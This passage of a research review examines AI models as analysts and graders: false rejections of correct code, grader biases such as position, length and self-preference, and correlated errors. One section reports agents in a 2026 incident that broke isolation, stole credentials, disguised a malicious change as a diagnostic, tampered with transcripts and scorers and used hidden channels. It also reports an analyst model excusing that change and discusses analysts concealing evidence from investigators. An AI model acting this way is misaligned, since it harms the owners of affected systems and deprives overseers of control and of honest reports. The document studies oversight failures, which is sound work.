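Who&When and Who&When Pro contain only failed runs, so neither measures how often a model blames a step when nothing went wrong. The nearest equivalent is a test in which models review correct code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a description of what a program should do and a program that did it, then asked whether the program met the description. In the first of three prompts, they asked only for yes or no. In the second they also asked for a short explanation, and in the third they asked the model to explain and fix any fault if it answered no.

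On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, 59% when it also had to explain its answer, and 73% under the third prompt, which also asked for a fix. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26%, 34% and 36% under the same three prompts. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking for an explanation made little difference, but asking for a fix raised false rejections from 26% to 34%. The third prompt did not state that the program was faulty, so asking for an explanation and a fix seems to have been enough to make the models more likely to report a fault.

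The longer prompts also made some models better at catching real faults. GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of faulty HumanEval programs under the shortest prompt and none under the two longer ones. The change is therefore partly that models became stricter, which is more useful for finding rare problems than for estimating how common they are.

The explanations for rejecting correct code mostly concerned substance rather than style. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of them and found that 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would show it. Another 14% faulted the program for breaking a requirement that was not in the description. Readers could refute many of these claims by running the program, but they can't test a claim that an agent ignored an instruction or acted in bad faith that way.

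### Which features of a task raise the rate

The evidence is strongest for questions that presuppose a finding. Ishikawa and colleagues, like Jin and Chen, changed the prompt and kept the data the same, so differences in the data cannot explain the change in error rates. Explicitly allowing the model to report that it found nothing is easy and often works. It did not work for Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, so a researcher still needs a null comparison on the model that will do the analysis.

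Once the same models could call a series random, they did better on random series than on nearly regular ones. This suggests that recognising noise is easier than correctly describing a real but incomplete pattern.

The evidence is less direct for the other features. Models did well at finding a particular quotation and badly at inferring a concept, a connection or a cause, but those experiments differed in their models and data as well as in how exact the question was. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy was lower on long logs, though longer runs may also have been more complicated.

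A request for the main reasons one agent does worse than another has all of these features. It assumes that there are reasons, the two agents' behaviour usually overlaps, there is no fixed standard for what counts as a reason, and the transcripts can be very long. None of these experiments measured how often models invent differences between two sets of transcripts, although the Hugging Face investigators caught their analyst models doing so.

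## What went wrong when AI agents analysed the Hugging Face incident

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were working on a set of hacking exercises. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but they found a way to exchange messages. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the exercises were scored.

Wijk and colleagues used AI models to analyse the incident and published an account of the errors they caught in the models' work. Unlike benchmark designers, they didn't know the right answers beforehand, so they had to find ways to check the analysis as they went. Some of the checks worked well, but they covered only part of what the models reported.

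### From 1,300 transcripts to a few snippets

The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Even if the transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, a person would need about 65,000 hours to read them, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and used about $400,000 in API credits that the company provided for free. OpenAI also raised their rate limit for its model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

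The investigators' main analyst model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worked as an agent and often directed large groups of other agents. Much of the analysis came from twelve scans of the transcripts, called sweeps. Each looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving humans or helping other agents without clear benefit to the agent's own task.

In a sweep, GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts one context window at a time (a context window is the text a model can take in at once). For each window, it listed the entries that best matched the behaviour, explained what was happening in them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. A second agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random samples, and sometimes had a subagent read a whole transcript. The second agent wrote a report on how common and serious the behaviour was, with the most notable examples. The investigators read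 these reports and some of the passages they were based on.

An event therefore usually had to pass several judgements by the same model before a person heard of it. If GPT-5.6 Sol left an entry off its list, the agent writing the report would probably never see it. Even so, for three of the twelve sweeps, the investigators did not have time to read and use much of what the agents had written.

### What the analyst models got wrong

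One analyst model compared two sets of transcripts and reported differences that did not exist. The investigators did not notice for some time. They don't describe the differences or give the prompt, so it isn't clear whether its wording implied that the two sets differed. The case shows that analyst models make this error in real investigations, but not how often.

OpenAI had selected the transcripts in two ways. It picked about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, and later supplied 1,196 that matched a simple search for use of the message board. Some transcripts were in both sets. The investigators needed to know whether the smaller set gave a fair picture of the incident. An invented difference between such sets could have led them to distrust sound results or correct for a bias that did not exist.

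Another analyst model left out a large amount of data when it prepared an early draft of a figure, and the investigators again took some time to notice. Errors like this are hard to spot because a chart of partial data still looks complete, and every point on it may be correct.

The investigators also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, but it found some real conflicts between agents. The search was still useful because people treated the agent's claims as leads to check.

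The sweeps also made mistakes, even though they had defined targets. When GPT-5.6 Sol looked for agents that had considered alerting a human, it flagged 10 cases, but Wijk and colleagues count only 3 to 6 of them as real, a precision of 30% to 60%. These false alarms did little harm to the conclusion that such cases were very rare, because they could only make the behaviour look more common.

Missed cases were a bigger problem. A sweep for messages sent outside the main board missed one of the channels agents were using, and the investigators learned of that channel only from a separate sweep for agents deleting messages. The search that found 96 transcripts in which agents had altered part of the record missed several others. The investigators found these gaps because they happened to have other evidence. They had none for most of the behaviours, so they could not tell how much the sweeps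 had missed.

The investigators could sometimes work around an error. GPT-5.6 Terra, a related model, sorted the messages by project. It seemed very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so the investigators merged the two categories. The result is less detailed but no longer depends on that distinction.

### Errors without a clear source

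Wijk and colleagues don't say whether one of their mistakes began with them or with an analyst model. They first thought that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often on the message board, was a phase of a joint project. On their third visit, when they had a fuller set of transcripts that let them trace almost any message to its author, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the agents' work.

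In another case, the sweep results included an event that seemed to have happened before the message board existed. The investigators think this result is wrong, but they can't say whether the estimated time was far off, the transcript was out of order, or the model misclassified the event. When a result depends on several automated steps, people may be able to tell that it is false but not which step failed.

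Some numbers depended heavily on definitions. In the published analysis, at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Neither number is necessarily a false pattern, and the investigators suspect that 20% is too low because the model interpreted its instructions narrowly. But across 1,300 transcripts, the gap is almost 400 agents, so either figure could mislead if quoted without its definition.

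At least one published count is probably much too high. The investigators list 351 messages that appeared to come from scripts designed to report on the scorer, which they identified using text patterns that an analyst model had helped to find. They explain in the methods appendix that agents often triggered these scripts by accident and that they expect most of the 351 to be false positives. The table in the main text gives the number without that warning.

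The same caution applies to the claim about why the agents attacked. Analyst models tagged the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts. These tags overlap too much to show which motive mattered more, so the investigators had an analyst model choose a primary motive for each agent. It chose the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

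The investigators did not have time to check the tags carefully, and they believe the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent might want other agents' transcripts because they would reveal how the scorer worked. The conclusion that most of these agents were interested in the scorer is fairly safe, because it would hold even if many of the tags were wrong. The ranking of the two motives is less certain, although quotations from the agents' reasoning also support it.

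### Taking the side of the agent in the transcript

The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In their main example, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as a temporary diagnostic test. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive.

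The investigators then had another analyst model review the case. Its review suggested that the original account might have overstated the problem, because the agent had received approval from "the board" and may have believed it also had the owner's approval. "The board" was the agents' own message board. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compared this reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers had approved the job.

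Checking quotations would not have exposed this error, because the agent did describe its change as a diagnostic test and other agents did approve it. The analyst models wrongly treated that approval as coming from someone entitled to give it. This may have happened because models summarising an agent's reasoning tend to keep the agent's terms, and "approval from the board" sounds legitimate if the reader forgets what the board was. The review also made the account less accurate, so a second reading by the same model does not necessarily correct the first.

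Wijk and colleagues write that this happened often, but they give no count and describe only one case in detail. In another case, which is harder to judge, an agent reasoned that a method would look "less suspicious", and an analyst model dismissed the remark because it concerned an automated filter, not a person. The analyst model may well be right, but the investigators listed the remark among their strongest examples of agents trying to avoid detection by humans, and put the model's objection in a footnote. One case like this is not enough to tell whether the model was making excuses or reading carefully.

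This tendency matters most for the finding that the agents rarely tried to hide from humans. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that reasoning about human detection was rare and weak, but a model that understated deception would report that too. OpenAI's researchers also had this impression, and their monitoring systems had found nothing notable, although that work was unfinished. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that stronger examples may exist, especially if there were only a few.

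The investigators also worry that this bias may have led their analyst models to exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents' work was. The agents were often excited about their own progress, and a summary that repeated their assessments would make a failed or pointless project sound like an achievement. In one case, agents put a lot of effort into getting a modified program loaded from a cache, but the investigators think it plausible that the plan could never have worked.

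### The checks that worked

The most useful check was to trace messages back to the agents that wrote them. On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and did not know how much of the attack these covered. They had an analyst model try to trace 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the model found the agent that wrote the message for only three of those.

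OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six of the fifteen. It then did the same with 2,000 random messages, about 300 of which were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of these to the transcripts. Allowing for some missed matches, it put the true share at roughly 30%. The analyst model had missed half of the matches OpenAI found among the original fifteen, but the investigators were right that most of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger dataset.

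They repeated the test on the larger set, again with 100 messages. The analyst model found the exact action that produced 93 of them and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the messages. One failure in 100 doesn't quite establish that on its own, because it is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%, but coverage was clearly far better than before. Because many transcripts had gaps, the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

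The investigators could also test their reconstruction of when things happened. The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so they developed a way to estimate it, with a good deal of help from analyst models, from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested this by removing a known time and estimating it from the times around it. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes.

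That test makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Known times tend to cluster, so most of the tests covered stretches where another known time was close by. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. The investigators therefore also asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions. The ten times they had read directly from the transcripts were correct to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated to within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to order the events of a day, but often not to tell which of two agents had an idea first if they had it only minutes apart.

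These checks succeeded because the questions had definite answers, such as whether an agent wrote a message or when it took an action. OpenAI had records of when actions took place. Wijk and colleagues report no comparable test of the sweeps that judged motives, deception or the importance of an event, so their figures for coverage and timing are better supported than their figures for motives.

METR had found a similar division in other kinds of work. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to verify. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or an understanding of adversaries. Analysing the Hugging Face attack required both,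 because the agents in the transcripts were trying to deceive other people's systems and their reasons for doing so were spread across thousands of messages.

METR staff worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent evidence. But the earlier one used benchmarks and open-ended challenges rather than records of a real incident, so its agreement with the later one adds some support.

### Whether the investigators had a better option

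The investigators argued that they could not have managed without AI, and the reading time alone makes that hard to dispute. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". His main conclusion was that nobody has a good way to understand or oversee what large groups of agents are doing.

The investigators believe that a competent human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI's errors and written more useful reports. They got somewhat better results by changing their prompts. They argue that the flawed analysis was still better than understanding very little of the incident, which was the alternative.

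That argument depends partly on the six days they had, though the original plan had allowed only two. With more time, three people still could not have read everything, but they could have checked more of the analyst models' output. They wrote some passages after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer look at the transcripts. One describes an agent that decided to risk its own task to benefit the others. They admit they do not know whether the analyst model had confirmed that the agent went through with it, a question that a few minutes with the transcript might have settled.

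The writer Sloan objects in *digital pantograph* that a model reading documents to answer a set of questions returns answers to those questions, whereas a person reading the documents also comes away with new ones. The investigation partly supports this. An early sweep for deception missed the altered transcripts, and the investigators found them only in follow-up work. They then added a sweep for such cases. Having a model read the documents did lead to new questions, but only after people followed up on its first results. They could not follow up on every result because there were a thousand pages to get through.

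### Whether the analyst model could have deceived them

Critics were more troubled that GPT-5.6 Sol was partly analysing its own behaviour, since it was the agent in 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in the larger set. Sloan pointed out that a sneaky model could claim that it had read all 1.2 million messages and found nothing.

The results are evidence against a wholesale cover-up. The analyst models reported that more than 90% of the agents active on the board at the time had joined the attack, and that hardly any had considered alerting a human. A model trying to protect the agents would have had good reason to hide both findings. The known errors also look more careless than strategic. It is hard to see what a model would gain by leaving data out of a draft figure, and the model that excused the malicious change gave its reason openly, so people were able to reject it.

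None of this rules out selective omission. A model could have reported most of the misconduct and left out the worst of it, and the investigators would have had little chance of noticing, because they mostly read passages the model had chosen. They also read some transcript excerpts at random, which gave them a small chance of catching widespread omissions but almost no chance of catching a few rare ones.

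An analyst model might also deceive people without any loyalty to other agents. METR found that agents faced with hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. A model given more text than it can handle might claim to have read everything so that it can complete its assignment. Wijk and colleagues did not report catching GPT-5.6 Sol doing this. Such deception seems a more likely danger at present than a conspiracy, since METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

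The problem also affects METR's conclusion in May that agents could not hide a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation by the company running them. If the company's investigators rely on similar agents to read the evidence, that conclusion depends partly on those agents being competent and honest.

### How the findings reached other readers

Some later accounts repeated the warnings about the analysis. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) noted that the AI investigators sometimes missed evidence or were confidently wrong. Albergotti focused on their unreliability and concluded that using AI to counter AI "came up short", though he gave little credit to the parts of the analysis that held up.

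Other writers had practical reasons to leave the warnings out. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, told readers that the post would treat the findings as accurate by default, to avoid repeating "METR reports that". This makes a long post easier to read, but it also presents a motive that a model assigned and nobody checked with the same certainty as a count that OpenAI helped to verify.

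Comparing the findings with OpenAI's account only partly solves the problem. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the assessment by METR and Redwood Research informed its own analysis, and Wijk and colleagues took some technical details of the attack from timelines by OpenAI and Hugging Face. Where the two accounts agree, one may have relied on the other.

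## Whether graders are biased and whether a second grader helps

When the Hugging Face investigators had an analyst model review another model's account of a malicious change, the review made the account less accurate. One case cannot show how often that happens. Graders provide better evidence because they return a score, label or choice that researchers can compare with a known answer. Experiments on graders show that their biases vary greatly with the model and the task. They also show that different models make many of the same mistakes, so a second grader helps, but much less than an independent opinion would.

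### The order of the answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three biases that researchers still test for. The simplest is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then checked whether a grader's verdict changed when they swapped the order of the two similar answers. Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all had a strong position bias, usually towards the first answer.

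Swapping the order of two answers tests a grader for position bias without human labels. If the grader picks the first answer both times, it has chosen a different winner each time, and at most one of those verdicts can be right.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) applied the test to four graders comparing summaries of 200 Guardian science articles. When the graders had to pick a winner, the order changed the verdict on between 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) and 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The favoured position depended on the prompt's layout. In seven of eight combinations of grader and layout, the grader leaned towards the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 strongly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. So a researcher can't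 assume that a position bias measured with one prompt will stay the same with another.

Position bias also changes with the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

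Two of these graders did worse in other studies. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between a research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the most visible position effects. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the summaries in 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order in only 142 pairs, and it favored the second position much less strongly.

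Averages can also hide position bias. A grader that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in equally many others would have a gap of zero on Norman and colleagues' measure. Rerunning the grader doesn't reveal the bias either. Qwen 3 8B had the largest position bias of the 21 graders, yet its verdicts hardly changed between runs, with a repeatability of 0.992 out of 1.

Researchers disagree about why order matters. Zarei and colleagues think that graders fall back on position when they see no clear difference in quality. That may be true of closely matched summaries, but it does not fit *Tampered ML*, where one design was worse. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one order, its explanation for the correct choice identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, according to another model that checked the explanations. Claude could evidently find the flaw, but it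 chose the flawed design in the other order.

Zarei and colleagues reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65% by letting graders answer "equal" and having them assess each criterion before deciding. Scoring one item at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the order in which the grader reads the possible scores can still affect the result. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order within the scoring rubric changed which answer ranked first on 15% to 41% of prompts. A scanner that sorts single transcripts into classes could be affected in the same way by the order of the classes.

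### Length and formatting

Length bias is harder to measure because longer answers often contain more useful information, so a grader that prefers them may be right. A fair test has to change the length without changing the quality. Zheng and colleagues tried to do this in 2023 by padding 23 answers with repeated list items.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested graders on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and supposedly no better. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so a fair grader would score zero. Llama 3.3 scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Soumik made 25 more pairs by cutting an answer short, so that the longer version was more complete. All five graders in the study preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time,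 so Claude Sonnet 4's slight preference for shorter answers in the first test was not a general dislike of long ones.

In the same study, formatting had a larger effect than length for every grader except Llama 3.3. When the content was identical, four of the five graders preferred headings and bullet points to plain prose, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76. Some of this preference could be a fair judgement about readability, but two people who read 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four graders.

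Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 graders, including Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seems to contradict the result on length, but they used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in quality as well as length. If the longer answers tended to be slightly worse, that could hide a preference for length. They also used only one set of instructions, and they warn against concluding that the bias has gone. Soumik's design tests for bias more directly, though its sample of 50 pairs is small.

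In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons, although winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers had the models rewrite each summary to about 10% of its article's length, the longer summary won 57%. Length therefore accounted for much of the original preference, but some of that preference may have been deserved, since a longer summary has room for more facts.

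A grader's bias toward longer answers can create a false difference between models when one is wordier than the other. Suppose two models are equally good, but model A writes the longer answer in 80% of comparisons. Suppose also that the grader picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. Model A then wins 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 56% of comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, a result that far from 50% would easily pass a significance test. Swapping the order of the answers would not remove this bias, and collecting more data would make the false difference look more certain.

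The same could happen with transcripts. If a researcher asks which of two agents worked more carefully, a biased grader may favour the agent that narrates every step and support that choice with accurate quotes from it.

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one correction for length bias, the length-controlled win rate. Researchers fit a statistical model that predicts the verdict partly from the difference in length, then calculate the win rate without the length term. This removes an unfair advantage from length, but it can also remove credit that a model earned by giving more complete answers. Researchers still need some comparisons between answers of known quality to tell how much of the length effect is bias.

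### Favouring one's own answers

The third bias that Zheng and colleagues described is self-preference, a grader's tendency to favour its own output. They had too little data to tell whether it existed. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, reported it in models grading news summaries and found that it correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own writing.

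A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Later researchers checked for this by comparing the grader's choices with an outside standard. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with objectively correct answers and looked at cases where the grader's own answer was the worse one. On one set of tasks, the 11 graders chose their own answer in 40% to 68% of these cases on average. For tasks without a single correct answer, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the judgements of three other models as the standard, which is weaker because those models can have biases of their own.

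Even objective labels don't fully solve the problem. If a model gets a question wrong, it is probably also bad at judging answers to that question, so it may pick a wrong answer whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only the grader's extra preference for its own wrong answer counts as self-preference.

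This comparison greatly changed the results. On a reading test, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average 33.5% probability of being the better choice, but it gave other models' wrong answers about 7.6 percentage points more, so it had no bias towards itself. Gemma 2 9B still clearly favoured itself on a set of open-ended requests, but its measured bias fell from 43.5% to 22.9%. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated experiments from four earlier studies, the grader's difficulty in judging hard questions accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

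Most of the graders in that study date from 2024 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about current models. The correction may also subtract too much. If two models give the same wrong answer, a grader will treat both copies alike, so the subtraction will remove any preference for mistakes that resemble the grader's own. That preference would still distort a comparison between models.

Being told who wrote an answer can bias a grader. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference on a task with no correct answer when graders did not know the author. Labelling a response as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even if the label was false. This matters for transcripts because, as Dubois and colleagues note, logs typically include the model's name. Researchers can remove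 the name before grading, but an agent may also identify itself in the text.

### Different models, same mistakes

A common remedy for self-preference is to use a grader from another developer. That works well only if the two models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across all pairs of the 71 models on one leaderboard, with 14,042 questions, the average was 60%. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choices.

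Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people who had never met would choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessers would. Two models can share an error because their training was similar or because the question is misleading. In either case, a second model used as a grader will often confirm the first one's mistake.

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. They found the same tendency when 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to grading than a multiple-choice test is.

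The same paper then used one model's answers as the answer key for marking the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it had made the same ones. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. The overstatement was often greatest for models from the grader's own company. Shared errors can therefore look like favouritism even when the grader has no information about which model wrote the answers.

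### Agreement corrected for chance

Some of the agreement between two graders would occur even if their judgements were unrelated. If 5% of transcripts contain a refusal, a grader that always answers "no refusal" will agree with a perfectly accurate human labeller 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, then kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Chance agreement depends on how often each grader uses each label. In the refusal example, p and c are both 95%, so kappa is zero.

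Correcting for chance agreement can make a grader look much less impressive. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons with objectively correct answers, Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 agreed with the correct labels 66% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.28 because guessing would get about 50% right. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed 96% of the time and had a kappa of 0.88.

Their larger gaps, of 33 to 41 percentage points on MT-Bench, are harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 85% raw agreement there and a kappa of 0.51. They describe the data as having three equally common labels, in which case 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw agreement figure leaves out cases that people had called ties, which may explain much of the difference. The general advice to report kappa is sound, but chance agreement alone probably doesn't explain the size of that gap.

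How researchers combine the human labels also matters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) re-examined claims that graders match or beat people. These claims often rest on comparing the grader with a pooled label from several raters, which can be easier to match than any one person's label because pooling smooths out individual quirks. When people and graders took the same test, people did better overall on all three benchmarks.

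In a panel of models, kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance but not for agreement that comes from shared mistakes. Two graders that make identical mistakes would have a kappa of 1. To detect this, researchers have to know the correct answers and check whether the graders make the same errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA for this purpose. It has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 60% of ten-option questions correctly. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would both be right on 36% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 2%, so they would agree on about 38%. If they actually agree on 60%, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.36. The full version also uses the probability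 each model gives each option, so two models that narrowly favour different options still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether graders give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Nine graders marked free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. The researchers used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each grader. Scores rose with similarity for every grader, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this correlation, because the models most similar to a good grader also tended to be accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

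In one case, the bias reversed a ranking. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

Another comparison of 130 models found that errors became more alike as accuracy increased, even between models from different developers. Harder questions explained little of the trend. These results are correlations in multiple-choice data from models that are now old, so they do not prove that similarity itself makes a grader generous. But they agree with Kim and colleagues' results, and newer models show the same overlap in errors.

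### How many graders a panel is worth

Statisticians can express the effect of shared errors as an effective number of graders. Suppose a panel has n graders whose errors all have the same variance, v, and the correlation between the errors of any two is r. The variance of the panel's average error is then

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

Without correlation, the second factor would be 1 and the variance would be v / n. With correlation, it grows with every grader added. A panel of m independent graders would have a variance of v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

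effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five graders with a correlation of 0.6 therefore count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5, independent graders. Adding more graders hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / r, which is about 1.7 here.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models, from seven developers, that judged whether one sentence followed from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested small open models and newer commercial ones on pairs of answers where the better one was known. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops.

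| Panel | Graders | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three commercial models were right 91% to 93% of the time, while the open models averaged 66% when they compared answers directly. But the commercial models' errors overlapped much more; good graders tend to fail on the same few difficult cases.

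The effective number describes how much averaging reduces random variation. It doesn't mean that two independent graders could replace the panel, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also depends on the kind of error. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 graders counted as about two when an answer was simply right or wrong, and as 2.3 to 3.8 people, depending on the task, when the aim was to reproduce how opinions were divided among human raters.

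Treating every vote as separate evidence can also produce a false finding, because 100 transcripts read by ten graders are still only 100 cases. Hossain and colleagues ran two significance tests on the same votes from ten graders. One counted each vote as an independent observation, and the other counted each pair of answers only once. The share of comparisons that were significant only in the test that counted every vote was 28% for one type of question, 22% for questions about facts, and at most 2% for mathematics.

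More elaborate procedures did little to correct for the graders' shared errors. Kohli tried weighting the graders by accuracy and estimating each grader's error pattern. The best stable method closed only 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a panel with independent errors. Asking the graders to reason step by step raised the correlation of their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

### Whether a panel still exposes the unclear cases

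A panel of graders that supplies few independent votes can still be useful if its disagreements show which cases a person should read. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several models partly for this reason.

The data from Kohli support the reply. The nine graders were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, but the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when they split. These rates imply about 280 wrong majority verdicts in 1,000 cases, about 250 of them in split cases. A person who reviewed every split could therefore have caught up to nine in ten of the panel's errors.

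However, the panel split on 681 cases, so the person would have had to review more than two thirds of the data. The sentences came from a collection designed to study human disagreement, so some of the panel's "errors" were defensible readings. Even the unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas Kohli estimates that the rate would have been about 0.02% if the nine graders had been independent.

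More accurate graders disagree less, so there are fewer disagreements to review, but those disagreements reveal a smaller share of the errors. For example, two graders might each be right 92% of the time when choosing between two answers, with an error correlation of 0.56, roughly as Hossain and colleagues found for the three commercial models.

| | Correlated errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
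| The graders disagree | 6.5% of cases | 14.7% |
| Both are wrong | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Share of one grader's errors that the other exposes | 40% | 92% |
| Error rate when they agree | 5.1% | 0.8% |

Reviewing 6.5% of the cases to expose 40% of a grader's errors is a good use of a person's time. But verdicts on which the two graders agree are only somewhat more reliable than a single grader's verdicts, which are wrong 8% of the time. A second grader is therefore much more useful for finding doubtful cases than for confirming the rest.

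Choosing graders from different developers helps in some tasks and hardly at all in others. In *SynthAVE*, the average error correlation was 0.53 for graders from the same model family and 0.34 for graders from different families. Kohli found a difference of only about 0.05, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

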